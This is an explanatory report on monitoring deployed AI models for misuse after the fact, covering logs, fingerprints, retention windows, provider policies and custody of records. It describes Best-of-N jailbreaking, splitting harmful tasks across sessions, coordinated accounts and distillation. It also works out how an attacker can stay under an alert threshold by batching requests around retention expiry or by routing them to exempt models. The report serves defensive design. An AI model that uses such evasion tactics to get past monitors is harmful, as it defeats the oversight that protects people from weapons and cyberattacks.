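# Monitoring deployed AI systems for misuse after the fact: logs, hashed inputs and pattern-based alerts

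## What monitoring after the fact is for

Companies that serve AI models forbid some uses, such as getting help with weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. Real-time filters check for these uses while the model handles a request and can block the request. After-the-fact monitoring, also called asynchronous or offline monitoring, checks recorded interactions once the model has answered, so it doesn't delay replies and can analyze many requests together.

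*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a help page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cites Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across multiple requests. A jailbreak is any technique for getting past a model's protections. In a Best-of-N attack, a user might ask for a program that steals passwords, be blocked by the filter, and then send 300 slightly reworded versions by evening, one of which gets through.

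If the filter stops 99% of such attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The true figure is probably lower because real rewordings are not independent. A filter that recognises the topic will tend to block most of them for the same reason. Still, a filter that scores each request alone ignores the earlier refusals, even though the series produces about 297 of them, for nearly identical requests from one source. An honest customer whose request is wrongly blocked might rephrase it three or four times, but hardly ever 300.

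*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests that the system has already denied. It argues more broadly that filters are local controls, which judge individual inputs, outputs or action sequences and miss threats spread over the whole system.

### Compared with real-time filters

A real-time filter has to check every request, most of them harmless, before the user notices a delay, which limits how large a model can do the checking. Its mistakes also affect customers immediately. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology filter so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. The broad filter disrupted the work of biologists with ordinary questions. When monitoring happens after the fact,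 a mistaken flag takes up a reviewer's time and intrudes somewhat on the customer's privacy, but it doesn't stop anyone's work unless the provider acts on it.

Screening exchanges as they happen now takes less computation, so there is less reason than before to wait until afterwards to judge a single exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a design that Anthropic published in January 2026, works in two stages. A probe that needs little computation screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes text), and only suspicious exchanges go on to a stronger classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds about 1% to the computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the design uses 40 times less computation than a single-stage version and refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

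A monitor can also look for patterns across requests as they arrive. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a real-time monitor that keeps track of earlier requests. It scores each request for suspicion, groups it with similar requests from all users, and calls a language model to read the related material only when the request or its group looks suspicious enough. About 99% of traffic sees almost no extra delay. But only monitoring after the fact lets engineers spend hours on a question, or search May's records for a trick they learned of in June.

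Monitoring after the fact can't stop the first harmful answer from going out. Brown and colleagues consider this decisive and argue that unless detection happens in real time, the attack succeeds. They are right about an automated break-in that takes an afternoon, but the delay matters less for slow projects. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to build a weapon of mass destruction would need dozens of answers over weeks, if not months. Catching that person in the first week still prevents most of the help. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough, which is also where a late alarm helps least.

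### How one provider combines the two

Anthropic wrote the safeguards report for the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a set of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was that capable and applied the protections as a precaution.

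In real time, language models check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. Offline classifiers later review the recorded traffic. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that these classifiers perform better because they are free of the real-time limits on computing and delay, but they cannot intervene immediately. They are used largely to check the real-time filter. They help Anthropic estimate how often it misses harmful exchanges and how often it blocks legitimate ones, and they find jailbreaks that engineers can train it against. The idea goes back to an October 2024 plan that is still on Anthropic's policy page (2026). In one version, a model that needs little computing power would scan the content and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.

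This makes offline detection useful even when it comes too late for the conversation that triggered it. Anthropic tested the repair step on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack exercises. A language model wrote variations on the older half, and a classifier trained on them cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though putting one into service can take days. But false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

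Outsiders cannot tell how good the offline classifiers are. Anthropic gives block rates for the real-time classifiers, such as 98.3% on a collection of attacks that had worked against an earlier version, but in its public report it says only that the offline ones can do better.

A risk report that Anthropic published in 2026 still lists both halves of the pairing among the ASL-3 measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, from February of that year, says the company has been working to improve the safeguards since activating them. The two-stage design replaced the older filters. The purpose of monitoring after the fact has also widened. In 2025 Anthropic wrote mainly about finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) includes retroactive analysis of misuse patterns among the model's defences. Since June 2026 the company has required 30-day retention of prompts and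 outputs for its most capable models, with exceptions for some customers, so that classifiers can search for espionage or extortion campaigns across many requests.

The roadmap that Anthropic updated on October 19, 2026 goes further in that direction. By January 1, 2027, the company wants a system that investigates suspected cyberattacks on some of its products with little or no human involvement. But its list of key ASL-3 elements consists of classifiers, access controls, red-teaming (attacks that a company commissions on its own systems), bug bounties and threat intelligence. The list omits offline monitoring, so Anthropic's written commitment to filtering is firmer than its commitment to monitoring, though the company says its specific tools may change.

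Another weakness of filters is that they protect only the traffic they run on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. After a gap like that, a company can find out what went through only if it has a record of the traffic.

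### Misuse that shows only across requests

At least five kinds of misuse call for a view over many requests. They overlap, and a serious operation may combine several.

- Repeated probing is the password case above. A change of account does not necessarily hide it. Six attackers spent two months trying to beat the monitor that Brown and colleagues built, under 1,159 user IDs, and kept reusing variants of the same tricks. The monitor flagged more of their requests as related material piled up across sessions (a session is one continuous conversation or agent run). Extra material within a single conversation soon stopped helping.
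- Decomposition splits a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless. Brown and colleagues retell a case from 2025 in which attackers went after thirty targets with Anthropic's coding agent, feeding it small, defensive-looking tasks such as mapping a system or validating credentials. Anthropic pieced the operation together from separate sessions. In the researchers' own simulation, a monitor that scored one transcript at a time caught nearly every attack split up within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread over separate ones. *Magnet* (2026) traces the same failure to safeguards that keep no state between sessions. Memory helps without curing it: in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), decomposition often got past a detector that tracked queries across conversations.
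- Coordinated accounts let one operator stay below any limit set per account. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In such networks a new account takes the place of each one that Anthropic bans.
- Large-scale copying uses a model's answers to train a competitor. The technique, distillation, is legitimate when a developer applies it to its own models. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts to three AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. That averages out at roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy office could reach honestly. One typical prompt asked for data analysis with complete and transparent reasoning. The purpose became clear only when variations of it arrived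 tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.
- Stolen credentials give an attacker someone else's good name. An API key is a secret string with which a customer's software identifies itself, and some customers have exemptions from the filters. A thief's single request can pass for the customer's own, while a break with the account's past behaviour may stand out. Anthropic also pays outside firms to look for leaked keys and for markets that sell them.

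### From record to response

The work runs through seven steps, which the password case can illustrate.

1. Record each prompt and answer, with the time, the account and the filter's verdict. Without the verdicts, the refusals look like ordinary requests.
2. Reduce the text to something smaller and less revealing, such as a summary or a fingerprint, a short value that stands in for the input. A common tool is the hash, a function that turns an input of any length into a value of fixed length, always the same one for the same input. Change one letter and an ordinary hash changes completely, so it would find exact repeats of the password request and miss the rewordings. A similarity-preserving hash gives similar inputs similar or partly equal values.
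3. Link the records that belong to one actor by means of correlators, such as a user ID, a payment method or an IP address.
4. Detect the pattern, here a long run of near-duplicates that the filter mostly blocked.
5. Alert someone when the evidence passes a threshold, perhaps 20 near-duplicates from one actor among all the records still held.
6. Review the alert. The user may be a thief, or a security researcher with permission to test the filter. Zhang and colleagues would have this stage rank alerts by severity and reconstruct the order of events, since some alerts will be false and the real ones differ greatly in harm.
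7. Act on the finding: suspend the account, train the filter on the version that got through, or warn the owner of a stolen key.

Later monitoring steps can't recover information that an earlier step discarded. If the provider deletes its records every night, a user who sends ten versions a day never reaches the threshold. How long a provider must keep records depends on the pace of the misuse. One day is enough for the afternoon of probing, but even 30 days is too short for a weapons project lasting several months, unless the provider keeps some fingerprint or score after deleting the text. Keeping records longer or in more detail also means holding more information about people who have done nothing wrong, and most design choices in such a system are about this tradeoff.

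### Measuring a detector

To illustrate the measures, suppose a provider has 1,000,000 active accounts, 100 of which are involved in serious misuse. This proportion is made up, and a real provider would not know its own.

Recall is the share of real misuse that the system flags. If it flags 80 of the 100 accounts involved in misuse, recall is 80%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it flags, measured here over the other 999,900 accounts. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It can be very low even when the false positive rate is tiny, because there are about 10,000 legitimate accounts for each one involved in misuse.

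Each figure needs a unit, such as per conversation or per account. If a system wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations and its errors are independent, a customer with 50 harmless conversations has a 64% chance of at least one flag. A vendor that quotes a 2% false positive rate per conversation could therefore flag far more harmless customers than one that quotes 2% per account.

Brown and colleagues measure recall as the share of attack campaigns caught, and the false positive rate as the share of harmless conversations flagged. In their simulated traffic, with ten harmless conversations for every attacking one, the monitor with memory caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of campaigns at false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. A monitor without memory caught 75.0% at 2.72%. With a hundred harmless conversations for every attacking one, recall fell to 65.8% with memory and 55% without, both at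 a false positive rate of 1.47%.

So memory helps by about ten percentage points at the thinner mixture. But the invented provider's misuse is a hundred times rarer still, measured by accounts, and the researchers found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The false positive rate of 1.47% is about thirty times the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic reports for its production filter. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but few providers would let a system block customers that often. The same detector is easier to defend as a source of alerts for later review, where a mistake does not interrupt anyone's work.

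## Deciding what to log and how long to keep it

A log of model traffic is a list of records, usually one per request. In the password case, a record might show that at 14:02 on May 6 account 7f3a sent 212 tokens to the company's largest model, and that the filter scored the request at 0.97 out of 1 and blocked it. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often whole words, that a model reads and writes.) Three hundred such records fit into a small text file, so companies rarely leave something out to save disk space. More often, they leave it out because outsiders, such as thieves or opposing lawyers in a lawsuit, might one day read it.

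### The fields of a log record

The table below lists ten fields, with the most revealing towards the end. Several of the signals come from a position paper by Zhang and colleagues, which sets out what a monitor should record for fourteen kinds of threat but does not measure how well the signals work.

| Field | What it lets a monitor detect | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Bursts of requests, or activity at hours when the account is normally silent | Working hours and busy periods |
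| Pseudonymous account (a code in place of the name) | Any pattern that depends on counting per customer | One customer's whole history, to anyone who can match the code to the name |
| Model | The same request tried on several models, or a sudden move to the most capable one | Which products a customer uses |
| Token counts | Bulk copying of answers, and text disguised with odd characters, which breaks into unusually many tokens for its length | The rough size of documents, little about their content |
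| Tool calls (the model's instructions to other software) | A payment far above the usual amount, or a junior user's request that sets off an action reserved for administrators | File names, addresses, database queries, sometimes passwords |
| Filter scores | A run of requests that score just below the blocking threshold | That somebody asked about a sensitive topic |
| Refusal flag | Repeated attempts at something the model won't do | A mark of suspicion against customers whom the filter blocked by mistake |
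| Fingerprint | Repeats of an earlier request and, with a suitable method, rewordings | Whether a customer sent a particular text, if the holder can guess the text |
| Summary | The purpose of a conversation, and projects split over several sessions | The gist of private matters, including anything the summary gets wrong |
| Full text | Whatever any later method can find | Everything the customer typed or received |

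Some log fields are useful only in combination. If the limit is 1,000 requests a day and an account sends 990 every day for a month, the times and the account code together suggest that the user knows the limit and is staying under it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a sign of slow, deliberate probing. Combining fields also exposes more about users. A law firm whose account suddenly sends long documents through the night is probably close to signing a deal, and an outsider could guess that without reading the documents.

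Logged tool calls expose more sensitive data than their position in the middle of the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe a travel agent program that books a flight correctly while its logging software records the customer's card number and security code in plain text. They recommend tracking the share of sensitive fields that the software masks before writing them to disk, and treating a drop in that share as an emergency. They also recommend logging who reads the logs, since an employee who repeatedly looks up the same customer may be misusing their access.

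Two other small fields are worth logging: the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the filter version. Zhang and colleagues note that a client who keeps setting the temperature to zero may be trying to extract text that the model memorised in training, and the setting reveals almost nothing about an honest customer. The filter version matters because a score of 0.6 can mean different things in May's version and June's, and a monitor that adds up scores without accounting for this will find patterns that aren't there.

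### Four levels of retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request, so it can check only one exchange at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges this limit in the company's existing safeguards for ZDR customers. The provider therefore cannot detect any of the five kinds of misuse from the previous section unless a single request reveals it.

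In practice, "zero" retention is seldom literal. Even for these customers, OpenAI may hold an encrypted cache of the model's intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours and audio answers for one hour, according to its developer documentation. It also still records administrative events, such as the creation of a new API key, according to its help page on audit logs. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises buyers to ask whether a promise of zero retention also covers metadata, telemetry and safety signals. If it doesn't, the arrangement belongs to the next level.

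A monitor with only scores and metadata can see 297 refusals in one afternoon, but can't tell whether they are one request reworded 297 times or come from a biology department with a shared account and an overcautious filter. Projects split into smaller requests mostly go undetected, as does copying through many accounts. The scores also preserve the filter's mistakes. If a trick fooled the filter in May, the record shows a harmless request, and there is no text left to score again.

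Derived representations, such as fingerprints and summaries, recover much of this. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes can show that the 297 requests were variants of one another. Summaries can put "mapped a company's network" next to "tested whether a list of passwords works". But details discarded by either method stay hidden. A summary that reads "helped debug a login script" omits the line that sends passwords to a stranger. Engineers can't search summaries for the odd phrase behind a newly discovered jailbreak, and a reviewer who doubts an alert can't check it against the original text.

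Keeping the full text solves those problems but intrudes the most on privacy. It still leaves out misuse that began before the oldest record, steps that the attacker took with another company's model, and accounts that the provider can't link. Some requests also look innocent even when read closely.

A provider can use more than one level of logging, deleting the text early and keeping the less revealing fields for longer. It then decides the length of each retention window separately.

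### What a window hides

Suppose somebody sends 90 related requests, one a day. The monitor raises an alert when it finds 20 related requests among the records it still holds. To keep the example simple, all 90 come from one account and the monitor recognises every one as related, though a real monitor would probably miss some.

With a one-day window, the monitor never counts more than one request, and with a seven-day window it never counts more than seven, so neither reaches the 20 needed for an alert, however long the campaign lasts. With a 30-day window, the alert comes on day 20, when 70 requests are still to come.

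An attacker who knows the rule can do better than one request a day by sending 19 at once, waiting until those records expire, and sending 19 more. Ninety requests take five batches with four waits between them, so the whole campaign lasts a little over four windows.

| Retention window | Most requests in view at one a day | When the alert comes | Shortest time to send all 90 without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
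| 1 day | 1 | Never | Just over 4 days |
| 7 days | 7 | Never | Just over 28 days |
| 30 days | 30 | Day 20 | Just over 120 days |

A longer window therefore slows a patient attacker without stopping them. Waiting four months would ruin many break-ins, because the target's owner may fix the flaw in the meantime, but it might not ruin a weapons project.

The provider could keep the short window and lower the threshold instead, but this would cause more false alarms. A threshold of seven would catch the steady campaign within a week, and would also flag an accountant who asks for the same report every morning.

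Keeping fingerprints for longer than text is a more promising compromise. If the text expires after 30 days and the fingerprints after 90, the attacker who works in batches needs just over 360 days. But alerts become harder to review. If the attacker sends 19 requests on day 1 and the twentieth on day 32, the first 19 texts are gone by the time the alert comes, and the reviewer has only one prompt and a list of fingerprints. That may justify watching the account more closely, but it is weak evidence for closing it.

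### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Under a rule introduced on June 9, 2026, Anthropic logs full text and keeps it for 30 days. The rule applies to the company's most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but businesses did. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had negotiated, with no way to opt out.

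Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, that it must store data "for a meaningful period of time" to connect misuse across sessions and accounts, and it points to thefts of business customers' credentials. Forrester lists another purpose, reducing the filters' false positives. Engineers can hardly correct a wrong block without seeing what the filter blocked.

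None of this explains why the period is 30 days rather than 20 or 60. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't claim the number follows from the argument. Forrester notes that the figure matches a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggests that safety monitoring is now close to government visibility. But that order is about access to models, so the matching number is weak evidence of any link to customers' prompts. Convention is a more likely explanation, since a reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025), Microsoft's support forum, already gave 30 days as the limit for the same kind of log in February 2025.

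By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one, but only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each access, and the reviewers can't suppress the entry. The log doesn't prevent a bad decision to look, but it makes it hard to look secretly, provided that somebody other than the reviewers checks it.

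Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days, except for content that its safety systems have flagged or that the law requires it to keep. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's general policy lets it hold flagged content for up to two years. After a false alarm, Anthropic can therefore keep an innocent customer's text about 24 times as long as usual. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the basic period as a minimum of "at least 30 days".

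The rule discouraged some organizations from using the models. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The DeepLearning.AI article says that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over the puzzles. Anthropic had expected some of this, writing in a risk report that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

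In September, Anthropic began allowing eligible businesses to use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. The permission is for a limited time, and Anthropic can withdraw it. By the company's own reasoning this leaves a gap, because the stolen credentials it worries about are those of business accounts. The permission is meant to last until customers can move to a system in which they store the records themselves. Anthropic released an early version of that system on November 23, 2026, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes as a public beta open to eligible organisations. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the 30-day requirement remains, but a business can now meet it in its own cloud account.

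The list of Covered Models has grown, most recently on November 9 with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Older models stay outside the rule, and eligible customers can still use them with zero retention. If the attacker in the campaign of 90 requests sends every second request to an older model under such an arrangement, the monitor has only 15 requests to check at any time and never raises the alert. Requests sent before a customer switches on retention for a workspace (a separate area within the customer's account) are also missing, because the change covers only later requests, as Anthropic explains in its instructions. The monitor would therefore start counting from zero for a campaign already 19 days old.

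### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft keep

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and derived data such as classifier outputs. The period varies by feature, and OpenAI keeps no such logs for audio transcription. Customers can apply for one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes their content from these logs, except for images and files in rare cases. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does the same and also stops the main text features from saving responses for later use. OpenAI can withdraw either exemption for particular models and customers, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

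Google's logging rules vary by product and model. For developers who use the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* policy, last updated in April 2026, sets a retention period of 55 days for prompts, added context and outputs. For companies that buy through Google Cloud, the rules are in *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, which also covers the two groups its title excludes. With ordinary Google models, Google may log a customer's prompts after a classifier flags something suspicious and store them for up to 90 days. With its one designated frontier model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days and turn them into "anonymized shingles", which are short overlapping runs of words that software can compare to measure how similar two texts are. With advanced models from other developers,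 such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

Microsoft does not say how many days it keeps data in its documentation for Foundry, its service for models from OpenAI and others. Its software looks for signs of recurring abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. By default, other software reviews the sample and stores nothing, and only material for human reviewers goes into a separate store. It is unclear whether the 30-day limit from the 2025 forum reply still applies. Customers whom Microsoft approves for modified monitoring are exempt from both the storage and the human review, and they can confirm this by checking that the ContentLogging setting reads "false". Microsoft warned in an earlier version of its guidance that detection may be less accurate without human review.

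| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Covered Models | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Eligible businesses, temporarily |
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses, classifier outputs | Up to 30 days for most features | Customers whom OpenAI approves |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context, outputs | 55 days | No exemption in the policy |
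| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Prompts, after a classifier finds something suspicious | Up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement, by default |
| Google Cloud, Google's frontier model | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Master Agreement customers avoid human review but not logging |
| Google Cloud, other developers' advanced models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Projects that the model's developer approves, for some models |
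| Microsoft Foundry | Samples for human review, after signs of abuse | No figure given | Customers whom Microsoft approves |

A shorter window that covers every request can be more useful for finding slow campaigns than the longest window in the table, which covers only suspicious prompts. A monitor with everything from the past 55 days would catch the 90 requests on day 20. A monitor with only the suspicious prompts from the past 90 days might never catch them. If the classifier flagged one request in ten, the store would hold nine, well short of 20. A project split into harmless-looking requests might leave nothing in the store.

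### Legal duties to delete and to keep

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives providers a reason to delete logs. Its principle of data minimisation allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and a companion principle limits how long the company may keep them in a form that identifies people. Neither principle sets a number of days, so a provider has to justify its own figure, which is hard to do if it has argued only for "a meaningful period". Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the law still applies to the log, at least if the provider can reverse the codes. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, so whether it applies to Google's shingles depends on whether they are truly anonymous.

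GDPR protects personal data, whether or not they are also trade secrets, and it permits a company to store them for a legitimate purpose such as security if the company can show that the storage is necessary and proportionate. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR is therefore too strong. Much of the resistance from banks and law firms has other causes. Customers told Anthropic that when a new party holds their data, they have to notify clients and change contracts, and that separate rules govern who may see privileged legal material.

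The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum retention period for logs, but only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These systems must record events automatically, and both the supplier and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

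A bank that builds a loan-scoring system on somebody else's model would therefore need to keep its own system's logs for six months, while the model's developer might delete its copy after 30 days. The Act doesn't require the bank's logs to contain every prompt in full. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must also assess risks and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no retention period for their ordinary traffic.

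Courts can override a deletion schedule. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased themselves. The duty to keep saving new logs ended that September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The orders therefore covered conversations of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

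A retention window is thus a promise to delete records on schedule unless someone with legal authority orders otherwise. Each record therefore needs an expiry date and a way to suspend it. A provider that can't hold selected records may have to stop deleting everyone's when it receives an order about one account. Better engineering wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, though, because the order it received was so broad.

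Child sexual abuse material is the clearest exception to zero retention. US law requires online providers to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and since 2024 it has required them to preserve what they report for a year. The law doesn't require providers to search for this material, but OpenAI scans images and files as customers submit them. If its classifier detects possible abuse material, the company keeps the image for manual review, even under zero retention. A provider that deletes everything else therefore still needs a small, tightly secured store and people with permission to open it.

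## Deciding who holds the logs and who may read them

How long a log is kept and who holds it are separate choices. A bank can keep 30 days of records on Anthropic's servers or in its own cloud account, and in principle a monitor can search them in either place. Many of the objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule in the summer of 2026 were about custody. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributes the revision to businesses' worries about how Anthropic would store and review their information.

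Custody of the logs may be split among one party that owns the storage, another that holds the decryption key, and a third that runs the search software. A contract may assign these three roles without specifying who is allowed to read a flagged conversation.

### Three arrangements

Suppose a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to send the 300 rewordings of the password request.

The provider can both store and analyse the logs. It copies each prompt and answer to its own storage, and its software raises an alert when it finds near-duplicates. If a thief is using a bank's stolen key, one of the provider's reviewers reads the text, sees what the thief wanted and suspends the key. This is the fastest arrangement, and it lets the provider compare the requests with other customers' traffic. But the same storage also holds the bank's legitimate work, which an intruder, a court or a dishonest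 employee of the provider might obtain.

**The customer stores the logs and the provider's software analyses them.** The provider answers the request, writes an encrypted record to the bank's cloud account and deletes its temporary copy. From time to time, the provider's software reads the recent records. If it finds the 300 rewordings, it sends the bank a list of the conversations that look suspicious and sends the provider a shorter alert without the text. The bank's security staff investigate. They can see in their own audit log when the software read the records and can cut off its access. The provider depends on the bank to keep the records intact and to report honestly on what it finds.

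**The provider stores the data under the customer's keys.** The records sit on the provider's servers, but the bank controls the service that holds the key. The provider's software must send a request to that service each time it reads a record. The bank can log or refuse these requests, and a burglar who copies the provider's disks cannot read the records.

Control of the key protects the bank less than it may seem to. OpenAI's Enterprise Key Management already lets businesses use their own keys for data that its services save for them. Customers may add restrictions, but OpenAI requires that it can still call the encrypt and decrypt operations, without which the software could hardly work. So while the arrangement runs normally, the provider can have any record unlocked, and the customer's real powers are to watch and to switch the arrangement off.

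### Two systems from 2026

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026. It extends the company's automated checks from single exchanges to related ones for business customers with zero data retention. The rollout began in September, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026).

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it privately before the public beta in November. EFS runs on Anthropic's platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Anthropic plans to add Microsoft's.

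| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | In storage that the customer controls; in August OpenAI was also developing an option on its own servers | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, including when OpenAI stores the text | The customer |
| What the provider learns from a flag | The category and severity of the alert | That there is an alert, plus monitoring metadata |
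| Who reviews the flag | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement from the signal alone | The customer's security team, which reports back to Anthropic |
| How the customer appeals | By choosing to send OpenAI relevant information | Anthropic described no separate procedure in its announcement |
| Availability in early December 2026 | Rolling out to approved customers | Public beta for eligible businesses |

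Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes. Anthropic says the software's targets include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. When the software finds something, it opens a "Safety Case", a record of the category of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Customers can feed these records into the software that collects their other security alerts.

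It is less clear how the customer's staff read what the software has flagged. Abdullahi writes that they review the transcripts, but Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that the stored records are in a protected format that the staff can't read directly. Both can be true if the staff use the identifiers to find the conversations in their own application's logs, or if Anthropic supplies a tool for opening the stored records. A business that joins the beta should test whether its staff can read flagged conversations before it needs them to, because it may otherwise receive an alert that they can't investigate.

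EFS also doesn't cover everything a business does with Claude. On Anthropic's own platform, it applies to requests made through the Messages API, the main way other software calls the model, in a workspace the customer has set up for EFS. Exame notes that it doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. So a law firm that uploads its contracts as files may still be leaving copies with Anthropic.

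Each of the three main elements of EFS (customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review) is optional. A customer can apparently leave the records with Anthropic and manage only the keys, which would be the third arrangement above. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage, for each read and write, and for moving data out.

OpenAI now offers PSP in two forms. Zero Data Retention with PSP requires customers to set up their own storage. Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, is for particular customers whom OpenAI has told in writing that they can no longer use a model with zero retention. OpenAI keeps their content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

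In August, OpenAI wrote that its personnel would have no copy of the customer's keys and so couldn't access the content. OpenAI's current terms for Private Retention don't mention customer-held keys, and the exception for legally required review makes sense only if somebody can make the text readable. Private Retention may therefore differ from the arrangement in the preview. Under Private Retention, OpenAI also keeps flagged content and a sample of other requests for its main text service, so a slow campaign of harmless-looking requests could leave few traces.

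OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its developer documentation now refers readers to the paper's Appendix A, but no public copy seems to be available as of early December 2026. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders would need the paper to check OpenAI's central claim that the system traces patterns across interactions without anyone at OpenAI reading them. Most outsiders still cannot check that claim.

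### Software has to read what it analyses

Encryption protects a stored record by making it look random. Two rewordings of the password request look unrelated once they are properly encrypted, so software can't group them until it has decrypted them. Methods exist for computing directly on encrypted data, but they are far too slow for running a large language model over a company's traffic.

In all three arrangements, then, the text is briefly readable in some machine's memory. A rule against human review forbids employees from accessing that machine, but it doesn't stop an administrator from copying the memory. Anthropic's warning about charges for moving data out suggests that, under EFS, at least some records also leave the customer's storage for the scan.

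The usual technical answer is confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a program is working on it. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that neither the operating system nor the machine's administrators can read it. The customer also needs evidence that the right program is running inside. Remote attestation provides it. Applied to monitoring, the process would go like this:

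1. The provider builds a version of its monitoring software and computes a hash of it. The customer, or an auditor whom the customer trusts, inspects that version and approves the hash.
2. A machine loads the software into a TEE. The hardware computes its own hash of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this hash with a private key. NVIDIA fuses such a key into each of its Blackwell processors during manufacture and never exposes it to software.
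4. The customer's key service checks the signature, to make sure that the chip is genuine, and compares the hash with the approved one.
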